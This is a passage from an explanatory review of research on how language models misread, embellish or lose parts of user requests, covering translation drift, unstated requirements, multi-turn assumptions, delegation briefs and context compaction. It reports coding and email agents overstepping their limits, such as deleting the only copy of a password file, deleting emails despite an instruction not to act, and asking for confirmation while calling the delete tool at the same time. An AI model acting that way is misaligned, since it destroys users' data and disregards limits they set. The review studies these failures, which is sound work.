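The two Claude models performed better overall, so they may have deleted less while altering about as much as the others. This result therefore doesn't necessarily show that newer models invent more. A separate analysis that sorted failures by type also found a smaller contrast, with deletion making up 28% to 43% of failures across the models. Still, it seems clear that checking only for missing content would overlook much of the damage that stronger models do.

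### Rewriting a text many times

If a request passes through several models that each reword it, small changes could accumulate. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* by having models translate short English texts into another language and back again, up to 100 times.

One news story began with a lorry driver fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds of translation into Thai and back, the car was only damaged and was worth "up to" £50,000. By the tenth round, a bus had been fined. By the fiftieth, the bus was receiving compensation and the story included an explosion on the road. By the hundredth, the compensation went to a small car.

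To measure the drift, Mohamed and colleagues split each new version into single facts and had another model check them against the original text. The score measures unsupported content but not omissions, so a version that dropped half the story but got the rest right would still score 100%. Translating through French caused little drift, but translating through Thai caused much more. In the most complicated chains, which used two models and four languages besides English, only about 5% of the facts in the text matched the original after ten rounds.

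Models were also told to rephrase 30 news articles repeatedly in English while preserving the full meaning. Accuracy still fell steadily over 100 rounds, and fastest when three different models took turns. The lost accuracy could come from invented details or distorted ones, such as the lorry that became a bus.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models. Each model in a chain had to rephrase the text, take inspiration from it or continue it. Perez and colleagues tracked the length, difficulty, positivity and toxicity of the texts, and asked whether repeated rewriting pulls different texts towards the same value. To estimate this, they fitted a line relating each property at the end of a chain to its value at the start:

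final value = I + s × initial value

If s is between −1 and 1, each additional chain brings the text closer to I / (1 − s), which they call an attractor. The strength of the pull is 1 − s. For example, if I is 300 characters and s is 0.4 for length, the attractor is 500 characters. A text of 1,000 characters would then shrink to 700 after one chain, 580 after two and 532 after three.

Rephrasing had the weakest pull on texts, and continuing them had the strongest. The result of a single step often did not predict what a text would be like after many. GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B tended to shorten texts, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B tended to lengthen them. Length is only a crude sign of added content, but these opposite trends are hard to reconcile with the idea that rewording generally adds content.

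Mohamed and colleagues found two ways to limit the drift, in tests with Llama-3.1-8B on 30 news articles. One was to set the temperature close to zero. Accuracy then dropped slightly in the first two rounds and stayed stable afterwards. This is likely because a model with almost no randomness gives nearly the same output for the same input, so a text that comes back unchanged once will keep coming back unchanged. The errors from the first rounds remain, however.

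The other was a stricter prompt, which told the model not to "add, omit, or modify any details". It preserved more of the original than a bare instruction to translate. Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy backfired, but they tested summaries rather than translations. A translator can follow an instruction to omit nothing, while a summarizer has to leave something out and decide which qualifiers matter. The models in the telephone experiments were also small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and larger ones may drift less.

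## Experiments with incomplete instructions

An article or a conversation usually contains most of what its summary needs, but a request often leaves out something the model has to supply before it can act. Researchers can study this by removing a detail from a complete instruction and observing what a model does.

With this design, the researcher knows what the imagined user wanted because they have the complete instruction. By contrast, someone judging a summary of the landlord email can only guess whether the tenant hopes to stay on good terms.

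These experiments are limited because most of them record answers and actions, not restatements. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete "the old branch" of a project that has three old branches, and the agent deletes the wrong one. The agent has acted on some reading of the request, but the deletion doesn't show whether it would have told a second model that the user wanted that particular branch deleted or said that it was guessing.

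A model can also satisfy an unstated wish without inferring anything about the user. For example, a model that starts every answer with a short overview will satisfy a user who wanted one but forgot to ask for it.

Removing a detail doesn't always make an instruction incomplete. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a set of 504 conversations in which a user reveals a task one detail at a time. The researchers labelled each conversation as incomplete until the user had given every necessary detail. Eight people checked the labels and found that some "necessary" details only confirmed what a model would assume by default, so the researchers stopped counting those details as necessary. Without this check, a study could treat a model's safe assumption as reckless.

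### Requirements that nobody stated

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied the standing instructions that developers write for applications built on a language model. They chose three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. For each, they collected 20 plausible requirements, such as warning travellers about the weather. Some came from developers' published prompts, and others from GPT-4o, which suggested what could go wrong or what was missing. They kept a requirement if at least one of three annotators considered it important.

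They then wrote prompts that each stated 10 of the 20 requirements, and used a program or a model to check the tested models' outputs against all 20. The checking model's verdicts agreed with people's 95.6% of the time. A tested model counted as having guessed an unstated requirement if at least 98% of its outputs met it.

By this standard, Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini guessed the unstated requirement in 41.1% of cases. They did best on format requirements (70.7%), such as starting with a high-level summary, and worst on requirements that apply only in certain situations (22.9%), such as the weather warnings. o3-mini, which reasons before answering, guessed about a fifth more of the requirements than Llama.

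Models may meet many unstated requirements out of habit rather than by guessing what each user wants. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers train common format preferences into models, which would then apply them for everyone. The results for model updates support this. When OpenAI replaced the May 2024 version of GPT-4o with the August version, the model became 48% less likely to produce easily skimmed text when the prompt didn't ask for it. The prompts and requirements were the same, so the model's habits must have changed. Across updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones.

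The 41.1% also leaves out additions that nobody wanted. A travel assistant that put weather warnings, visa reminders and transport options in every answer would do well on this test, even if another developer wanted none of them. The figure therefore measures how often a model's defaults match what developers might plausibly want, not how often models go wrong by adding things.

Stating every requirement in the prompt, the obvious remedy, worked poorly. Models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when the prompt stated it alone. When the prompt stated 19 at once, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. A few requirements conflicted with each other, but many of those that models met less often had no obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to follow an instruction to use analogies and examples.

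Yang and colleagues used a program to search for the best subset of requirements to state, leaving out those a model already met. This raised accuracy by 3.8% on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. A restatement that spells out every plausible wish could similarly make a model neglect the few things the user asked for, even if every added wish were correct.

### Assumptions made early in a conversation

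Users often supply missing details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models then correct their earlier assumptions. In one example, a school maths problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants to know when he will have 60. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

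In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other facts follow one message at a time, with the melting last. A model that knows the rate and the target might answer "three hours", which assumes that no snowballs melt. (One of the messages says that Jay's opponent is his sister, which makes no difference to the answer.)

Laban and colleagues split 600 instructions in this way, across six tasks that included programming, database queries and summaries. They tested 15 models, from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since replaced all of them. Scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction at once. When the researchers gave the same pieces together as a list, scores were 95.1% of those for the original instruction, so the new wording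 can't explain most of the drop.

Early answers seem to be part of the problem. In the programming and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. However, the models determined when to answer, so the problems they answered early may have differed in other ways.

In a further test that gives better evidence, Laban and colleagues added a final message repeating everything the user had said, and compared the results with those for a single list of the same details.

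| Average score on four tasks | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Details spread over several messages | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| The same, with a final message repeating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All details in one list at the start | 84.4 | 90.9 |

The final message contains everything needed for the task, yet GPT-4o scored 14 points lower than it did with the list alone. The rest of the conversation, much of which is the model's own earlier answers, must account for most of that gap. Laban and colleagues suggest that long answers contain more assumptions, which the model may later treat as the user's requirements. The two reasoning models they tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote answers about a third longer than the others and did no better.

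Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, defend the early assumptions. They argue that training rewards helpful answers and often penalizes evasive ones, so it makes sense for a model to give a provisional answer that would suit a typical user. They blame the exchange between user and model. In the experiment, another model played the user and never objected to a wrong assumption. It supplied the next detail instead, which the assistant could take as a sign that its answer was acceptable.

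This is a fair criticism of the simulation. A person who read "three hours" might well reply that the answer is wrong because the snowballs melt. Laban and colleagues think real conversations go worse than their simulated ones, because real users may never supply all the details. But real conversations could go better when users read the answers and correct them.

Liu and colleagues also argue that larger models or better training cannot close the gap, because the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intent. That information is missing from the first few messages, but the user has supplied every detail by the last one, and models do well when they get the same details in a list.

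Training has closed much of the gap for at least one model. In *Found in Conversation* (2026), training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on split instructions from 44.7% to 71.7%. Part of that training taught the model to wait until the user had finished before answering, which fits the view that early answers cause some of the gap.

### Missing documents

A model that answers too soon in the snowball problem can still recover, but in *Beyond Facts*, Hao, Yu and You (2025) tested requests that a model could not carry out because part of the material was missing. In one task, the model had to judge how well a person's response answered a question based on an article. The researchers removed the question, the article or the response. In two other tasks, the model had to compare three articles, one of which was missing. A good reply would point out the gap and either ask for the missing text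 or decline.

Hao and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two Llama 3 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Sonnet and Mistral 7B. Depending on the model, 7% to 29% of replies to the first task were free of errors, as were 4% to 22% of replies to the tasks with three articles.

Some models changed the request into one they could carry out. They judged how well the response summarized the article instead of whether it answered the question. This is close to a bad restatement, because the models did a reasonable job of something the user had not asked for.

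Other models made up the missing article. Some wrote about it as though the user had supplied it, while others labeled it hypothetical and then continued. The second kind of reply is still not what the user wanted, but at least the user can see that the article was invented.

Hao and colleagues did not report how often each of these happened, and their main figures don't show this. They counted a reply as free of errors only if GPT-4o gave it full marks for meeting a list of requirements, and a reply could lose marks without inventing anything. They compared this scoring with human judgement only on a different part of their benchmark, where nothing was missing from the instructions and the models had to meet several conditions at once.

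### Learning when an inference fails

An inference that is right for most users can be wrong for a particular one. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi et al., 2026) tested whether models stop making an inference when it is repeatedly wrong for the same person. The experiment builds on the idea that implied meanings can be canceled.

The task was to build structures from coloured blocks on a grid. In one example, the speaker asks for a stack of three green blocks and then for "a yellow stack" to the right of it, without giving a height. Most people would make the yellow stack three blocks high too, because the speaker would presumably have mentioned a different height.

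Each session had two speakers, who gave 20 instructions each. Eight of the 20 were complete, six left out a colour and six left out a number. "Pragmatic Pia" left something out only when the builder could infer it from the previous structure. "Literal Lisa" left out just as much, but the obvious inference was right for only four of her 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt, the builder saw the structure the speaker had meant, and so could learn that the obvious inference was reliable for Pia but not for Lisa.

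Bila and colleagues ran 30 sessions with each of three models. The models rated their confidence from 1 to 4 after every attempt. The table covers the incomplete instructions.

| Model | Made the expected inference with Pia | Made it with Lisa | Confidence lower with Lisa by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 0.28 |

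All three made the inference without any examples or instructions to do so. They mostly kept making it with Lisa, although it was wrong two times out of three. This may be reasonable, since a builder who doesn't know the height of the yellow stack has to choose some height, and three may still be the most likely. The confidence ratings are more revealing. A builder who has learned that Lisa is unreliable should at least be less sure, but Claude's ratings hardly changed.

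The gap in confidence between complete and incomplete instructions from Lisa was larger for the human participants than for any of the models. Some people kept making the obvious inference but with less confidence, while others began to vary their guesses. Of the models, GPT-5.1 behaved most like the human participants. Gemini began to treat Lisa as unreliable and, when Pia came second, treated her as partly unreliable too. People rarely carried their distrust over to Pia in this way.

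The choice of models may have understated the difference between models and people. Bila and colleagues left out Llama 3 70B and Grok 4.1 after a pilot because both reported full confidence almost regardless of the instruction.

In a second experiment, the models could ask a question before building instead of rating their confidence. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a question cost 5 but always got a correct answer. If a guess is right with probability p, the expected scores are:

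guess: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

ask: 10 − 5 = 5

Asking is better whenever p is below 0.75. With Pia, the obvious inference is always right, so a builder should guess and earn 10 points. With Lisa, it is right a third of the time, so guessing loses about 3 points on average, while asking gains 5. Once a builder has learned how the two speakers differ, it should ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions and never ask Pia.

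None of the models did this. Gemini asked Pia an average of 11.75 questions and Lisa 12, while Claude asked them 8.5 and 9.5. GPT-5.1 asked either speaker almost no questions and built the right structure only 73.1% of the time, compared with 85.6% for Gemini and 89.4% for Claude. GPT-5.1 had shown the largest drop in confidence with Lisa in the first experiment, so a model can report lower confidence and still ask almost no questions.

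The human figures for questions are harder to compare with Claude's because they include only the half of the participants who asked any questions, and those participants got no reply. They asked questions on 37.1% of Lisa's instructions and 27.5% of Pia's, so they did distinguish between the two. Claude's averages over all instructions were 47.5% for Lisa and 42.5% for Pia, a gap about half as large.

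Bila and colleagues also asked the models to describe the two speakers. All of them correctly identified Pia as easier to follow, but their explanation, that Lisa left out more information, was false. A model's account of how a user communicates may be unreliable in the same way, even when the model has adapted to that user.

### Acting outside the user's limits

Wrong guesses do more harm when the model can delete files or change a running system. A coding agent is a language model plus a program, often called a framework, that lets the model read files, edit them and run commands. The same framework can often run different models.

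Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave agents harmless requests and checked whether they did anything the user had not authorized, explicitly or by implication. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files, two of which are obvious rubbish and two of which belong to the project. The fifth, ".env.old", looks like a leftover but is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the two rubbish files and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five when running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

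Qu and colleagues ran a pilot experiment in Claude Code with three models. They used 76 scenarios, each in two versions that were identical except that only one version's prompt included a statement of what the user had authorized.

| Model running in Claude Code | Out-of-scope actions with the statement | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

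Removing the statement made a significant difference for all three models. GLM-4.6, which is not an Anthropic model, had the largest relative change, from none of the 76 scenarios to 13.

These scenarios probably exaggerate the usual effect. Qu and colleagues selected them by hand, and when they varied four other features of the scenarios at the same time, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. In another version of the hand-picked set, MiniMax went out of scope in 6.6% of scenarios without the statement, compared with 21.1% in the original version.

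The framework made a larger difference than the model. Across the 500 scenarios of the main benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code, 10.4% in Gemini CLI, 5.4% in Codex CLI and 1.1% in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing. The scoring program was somewhat strict. A person rechecked 50 runs and found that about a quarter of those the program had flagged were acceptable, all in one type of scenario.

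### Vague targets

Removing a statement of limits is only one way to make an instruction incomplete. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separately varied how clearly an instruction stated the action, how exactly it identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared live system. Their benchmark, UnderspecBench, has 69 tasks in running software systems, such as deleting old branches or undoing a release. They wrote 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in all. The files and tools stayed the same.

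They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in the OpenCode framework. They also tested Haiku in Claude Code and Codex-5.1-mini in OpenAI's Codex. The agents could act without asking for approval. When an agent acted, it affected the wrong thing or went further than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the combination of model and framework. Including runs in which the agent did nothing, the range was 27.0% to 46.3%.

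How precisely the instruction identified the target mattered most. When it named the target exactly, agents did the right thing and nothing else in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", that share fell to 8.6%, and agents changed the wrong object in 75.1% of such runs.

The test's design partly causes a fall of this kind. If "the old one" fits several objects and only one counts as correct, any agent that picks one will usually be wrong. The agent's error is acting at all when the instruction doesn't specify which object to choose. Ji and colleagues found that agents acted in 70.9% of runs with the clearest targets and still acted in 59.5% with the vaguest.

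The possible damage had almost no effect on how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and in 64.0% when it would reach a shared live system. A human assistant would presumably be more likely to check when unsure which database to delete than when unsure which draft to print. The study had no human participants, though, so we can't tell from it how large that difference would be.

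Models also differed in how often they asked users what they meant. Haiku asked in 38.3% of runs in OpenCode and 44.5% in Claude Code, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7%. The framework mattered here too, since Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode.

### Unrequested changes after clear instructions

Agents also do unrequested things when the task is clear. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on about 7,400 tasks, such as completing a named function, deleting a named file or testing a piece of code. The agents were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B in three open-source frameworks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code.

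When GPT-5 completed functions in OpenHands, it also changed their explanatory notes in 59.3% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in only 2.2%. But when the task was to run or test existing code, Claude left behind unrequested files in 79% of cases, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in OpenHands made unnecessary changes to the computer's setup, such as installing packages, in 53%.

The highest figure, 98.5%, is for a different fault. It is the share of run-and-test tasks in which Gemini, in the Agno framework, either failed to read a file it needed or read files it didn't need. The published rate combines these two opposite errors.

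Many of these changes are minor compared with deleting the only copy of a password file. Testing a function often requires a test file, and Do and colleagues allow an agent to create one as long as it cleans up afterwards. A user might not mind if the agent left the file behind. But these tasks leave much less room for misunderstanding than those in UnderspecBench, so it's harder to attribute the extra changes to a vague request.

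### Misreading a request and exceeding it

When an agent does something unrequested, it may have misunderstood the request, or it may have understood the request and gone beyond it. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete the temporary files in a folder, and the agent also deletes a backup. It may have mistaken the backup for a temporary file, or it may have known the difference and deleted the backup anyway to make the folder tidier.

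Either error would delete the backup, but the two would look different in a restatement. An agent that misread the request might write "I'll delete the three temporary files, including the backup", and the user could object. An agent that was about to exceed the request could restate it accurately as "I'll delete the two temporary files" and then delete the backup too.

Some cases fit neither description. If the user asks the agent to remove "the old one" and there are four old ones, the instruction has no single correct reading for the agent to get wrong or go beyond. An agent that picks one fills the gap with a guess and treats the guess as part of the instruction. This is the closest these experiments come to unrequested interpretation, though the guess appears in an action instead of a restatement.

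One way to tell whether a model misread a request or exceeded it is to state the limit and see whether the behaviour stops. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went out of scope in 12 of the 76 scenarios without a statement of scope in the prompt, and in three with one. Those three look like cases of exceeding, unless the model misread the statement as well. The extra nine might be misreadings that the statement would have prevented, but the statement could also work as a reminder of a limit the model had already understood, so these nine are uncertain too.

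The differences between frameworks suggest that misreading is not the whole explanation. Given the same requests, the same model went out of scope about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. It seems unlikely that it understood the requests that much better in OpenHands. However, frameworks give models different standing instructions, which could affect both how a model reads a request and what it is allowed to do.

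Do and colleagues take the firmer view that the faults in their tests are failures of action control, which better prompting would not fix. They tried adding general rules to the prompt, such as inspecting the relevant files first. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average rate of faults went from 12.8% to 13.0% in one framework and from 18.2% to 17.0% in another. When they also gave the agent a small set of special-purpose tools chosen for each task, the rates fell to 6.1% and 12.3%.

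A tool that can edit only one function prevents unwanted edits elsewhere whatever their cause, so the success of the tools doesn't settle the question. The failure of the rules is better evidence, but these rules were general advice. Qu and colleagues tested a statement of what the user had authorized in the particular task. It made a large difference in their hand-picked scenarios, so specific limits may work even where general warnings fail.

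A more direct test would have the agent write down what it thinks the user wants before it acts, then compare that account with both the request and the agent's actions. Unrequested additions in the account would suggest that the agent misread the request or guessed, while additions that appear only in its actions would suggest that it exceeded what it understood the user to want. The three studies of coding agents scored actions and did not make this comparison. Writing the account could itself change what the agent does next, much as a statement of scope in the prompt does.

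## Records of systems that rewrite requests

Some systems leave a written record of how they restated a request when they brief other models or summarize long sessions. Researchers who have these records can compare them with the user's own words. This is the most direct evidence on unrequested interpretation, although much of it comes from tests that researchers set up rather than from everyday use.

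### Briefs for a second model

*Lost in Delegation* tested how well Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B find facts when they delegate the search. The requests covered the release years of books, the ages at which people won Nobel Prizes, countries' economic growth rates, and the launch years of products. Most were for several facts at once, such as the release years of five books.

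For each subject, the researchers wrote some requests about facts from before the models' knowledge cutoff (the date their training data ends) and others about facts from after it. The older books came out between 2014 and 2019, and the newer ones in 2026.

Each model answered every request in four ways: from memory, by searching the web, by delegating every item, and by delegating only the items it could not answer. To delegate, it wrote a brief for a helper, a second copy of the same model that could search the web. The helper saw only the brief, and the first model saw only the helper's final answer.

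| How the model worked | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 53% | 1% |
| Searched the web itself | 77% | 75% |
| Could delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Had to delegate | 77% | 66% |

Delegation made little difference for older facts but lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points for new ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell the most. On the 2026 books, it got 91% right when it searched for itself and 60% when it had to delegate.

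To see what the briefs had added, the researchers used another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to compare each brief about a book with the user's request. The model copied any words that narrowed or changed which work the brief was about. These could be a medium (such as "book" or "film"), an author, a date, or a rule for choosing between works with the same title. The model had to include correct additions as well as wrong ones and ignore instructions about the answer's format.

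GPT-5 added the most. When it had to delegate, it stated the medium in up to 98% of its queries about older books. The next table shows how often its additions were right, counting only queries where it added that detail.

| How GPT-5 worked | Medium right, older books | Medium right, new books | Author right, older books | Author right, new books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searched the web itself | 91% | 63% | 96% | 0% |
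| Could delegate | 76% | 4% | 84% | 0% |
| Had to delegate | 93% | 6% | 95% | 0% |

For older books, only about 7 in 100 of GPT-5's required briefs named the wrong medium. For new books, nearly every brief that named a medium named the wrong one. GPT-5 named authors much less often for new books, and never correctly. When the other models had to delegate, their share of correct media was also lower for new books, falling from 64% to 0% for Claude, 69% to 22% for Qwen and 58% to 21% for gpt-oss.

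### How a novel became a song

One of the 2026 books was *The Night We Met*, a novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5's training data ended in September 2024, so it could not have included the novel, but it did include a song with the same title. GPT-5 therefore asked its helper for the release year of "the song 'The Night We Met' by Lord Huron". The helper returned 2015, which was correct for the song but not for the novel the user had asked about.

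GPT-5 didn't contradict anything the user had written. In the study's sample request, the user asks for "the release year for each of the following" and then lists titles, without mentioning books. The user could easily want the song, since people usually speak of a song's release and a book's publication. The other titles on the list might have suggested books, but they were from 2026 too, so GPT-5 had no training data on them either.

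"Song" was therefore a plausible inference from GPT-5's training, but the brief presented it as part of the request, which makes it an unrequested interpretation. If the brief had given only the title, the helper might have found both works and reported the ambiguity.

A helper can also keep following a wrong brief when the evidence contradicts it. For *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett, GPT-5 asked the helper about "the most notable film or short film titled exactly 'The Calamity Club'". The helper's search results pointed to the novel three times, but it still guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave that as its final answer.

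The same habit is useful when the model has learned about the right item. In one brief, the first model drew on its training to name Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, a detail the user had left out. The book shares its title with a city in Florida, so the author's name made it easier for the helper to find the right work.

For a new book, the model has no correct detail to supply, but it may have learned about something else with the same name. A title that exactly matches a well-known song gives the model no hint that it might refer to something unfamiliar. The fall in the number of authors GPT-5 named suggests that it sometimes left the author out when it had no match. It usually did guess the medium, and most of those guesses were wrong.

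GPT-5's additions were much more reliable when it searched for itself, at least for the medium of new books (63% versus 6%). This may be because a model doing its own searches can learn from the first title that the list contains novels. It can also correct a bad query after seeing the results, while a helper sees only the brief.

The models also added more to briefs than to their own search queries. A brief is normally longer than a search query, so this doesn't show that delegation itself makes them interpret more. The researchers had also told the delegating models to make each subproblem "self-contained", which encourages what Klaudy calls pragmatic explicitation. No people wrote briefs for the same requests, so the study can't show whether a human assistant would have added less.

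Another limitation is that a model identified the additions. The researchers checked a different model-based judgement, about repeated searches, against human annotators, but they report no such check for this one. The figures for the medium are probably sound, because spotting the word "song" in a brief is easy, but deciding whether a longer description changes which work the brief is about takes more judgement.

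Wrong additions explain only part of the lost accuracy. GPT-5's largest drop was on questions about economic growth in 2025, from 89% to 35% when it had to delegate, and a country is unlikely to be mistaken for something else, such as a song. In one case, the first model told a helper to use the World Bank's website, which blocked the helper. The helper didn't report this, so the first model kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. Telling helpers to report blocked pages raised GPT-5's accuracy only to 44%.

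### Rewriting prompts to get better answers

Developers may want a model to add details, because a fuller prompt can lead to a better answer. In *Conversational User-AI Intervention*, Sarkar, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this on about 4,900 real conversations in which the user seemed dissatisfied with one of ChatGPT's answers. They had a model rewrite the message that led to that answer, generated a new answer, and asked GPT-4o which of the two answers was better.

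The rewriting model first classified the message as needing no change, some change or a heavy rewrite. For each rewrite, it had to state whether it had added information that was not in the message or earlier in the conversation. If so, it listed its assumptions about the user's goals and rated each one's plausibility and importance to the rewrite as high, medium or low.

Listing the assumptions marked them unusually clearly as inferences, but only the researchers saw the list. The chatbot received only the rewritten message, where the assumptions looked like the user's own words.

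Five of the researchers checked a sample of 100 rewrites. They found assumptions in 74 and rated them "very" plausible in about 48 of those (65%). They also judged that 74% of the rewrites clearly preserved the user's intent, 21% somewhat preserved it and 5% did worse. The original users did not take part, so these figures reflect what seemed reasonable to someone reading the conversation.

Rewrites that only restructured a message or made it more concise, without adding information, tended to preserve its intent. Among the software requests, the rewrites that scored poorly on intent were often meant to make the message more specific or to spell out its goal.

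Most of the poor scores, however, came from writing requests with explicit or inappropriate content. The model often replaced these requests with more acceptable ones. In one case, it listed the assumption that the user wanted a story to be "interesting or humorous, rather than inappropriate". That looks more like a content policy that the model attributed to the user than a guess about what the user wanted.

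When GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the answering, the judge preferred the new answer in 80% of cases. Rewrites did slightly better later in a conversation. GPT-4o's new answers won 83% of the time from the fifth turn onwards, compared with 78% in earlier turns. This fits the idea that a model guesses better when it has more of the user's words.

It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the rewriting. The original answers came from the versions of ChatGPT then in use, and the study does not compare the new answers with GPT-4o's answers to the unchanged messages. Sarkar and colleagues also chose conversations in which the first answer disappointed the user, so a second attempt at the unchanged message might have looked better too. The model that wrote the answers clearly mattered, since Llama-3-8B's rewrites won 36% of comparisons when it answered them itself and 59% when GPT-4o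 answered them.

There was also no clear link between how plausible an assumption was and whether the new answer won. (The paper's conclusion states that there was, but its results section reports none.) Plausibility doesn't measure how much harm a wrong assumption would do. One winning rewrite assumed that the user wanted a step-by-step guide, which does little harm if they only wanted the result. Another rewrite, which lost, assumed that the user had Excel 2016, and instructions for the wrong version may be useless. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that early in a conversation the model should ask instead of guessing.

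### A summary that lost "don't act"

Summaries raise the opposite problem, because they have to leave things out. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an agent had started deleting her emails although she had told it to confirm before acting. The agent had reportedly just gone through compaction, which replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary.

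Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on this incident in *Lost in Context Compaction*. An agent running gpt-oss-120b had access to an inbox of 460 emails. The user asked it to suggest which ones to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". When the record passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a summary replaced it. The user then sent a message such as "Keep going", which did not authorise any deletions.

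Wang and colleagues produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times, wording the message differently each time. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations.

| Did the summary keep the instruction? | Continuations | With deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 25 | 2 (8%) |
| No | 75 | 28 (37%) |

The gap is large, but there were only 20 different summaries, five of which kept the instruction, so the evidence is weaker than evidence from 100 separate sessions would be.

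In one session, the summary left out "don't act" and changed "suggest" to "delete". It described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten. Someone who saw only the agent's behaviour would count this as an out-of-scope action, like those in the experiments with coding agents, but the summary shows that the agent was following a distorted version of the request.

That explanation doesn't cover every case. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations. In one, it wrote a statement that resembled approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

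### How many constraints survive

Wang and colleagues call the instruction not to act a side constraint. A side constraint limits how an assistant may carry out a task without changing the main goal, and it stays in force until the user changes it. Other examples are "use metric units" and "don't open the confidential folder".

Wang and colleagues measured how often compaction loses such constraints. They wrote 15 and added one at a time to the first user message of a long record, using 50 records each of ordinary chats, agents using tools and agents doing web research. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the constraint. A person labelled 50 of the summaries and agreed with GPT-5.4 on all of them.

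On average, 17% of the constraints survived across eight compaction methods in three settings, with individual results ranging from 0% to 98%. Two of the methods don't write a summary. One keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes words it scores as unimportant, so it's no surprise that they kept almost none of the constraints from the first message. Without these two, the average is about 23%.

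The best methods used a prompt from Pi, an open-source agent tool. That prompt reserves a section of the summary for the user's constraints and preferences. With Anthropic's more general prompt, the summary should include anything that would help to continue the task.

| Model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
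| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini did better even though its records were more than twice as long, so the choice of model matters as well as the prompt. The constraints section helped both models in tool use and research, but not in chat.

The chat records were an extreme test. Wang and colleagues made each one by joining about 128 conversations on similar topics, and put the constraint in the first. The constraint began with "For the rest of this session", but few people would expect an instruction to last through more than a hundred other conversations. The summaries were only about 400 to 600 tokens long, which left little room for each topic.

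A second test avoided this problem by using 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues, the posts where people report bugs or request changes to software. It paired them with the records of coding agents that had worked on those issues. No method kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. The artificial chats therefore exaggerate the loss, but most constraints were lost in this test too.

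Constraints stated earlier were also more likely to be lost. With Pi's prompt and tool-use records, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. In records of only 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90%.

### Which instructions disappear first

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller loss in real work. They took 44 sessions of people using a coding agent, each with at least one compaction. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied, then judged that the next summary kept 81% of them.

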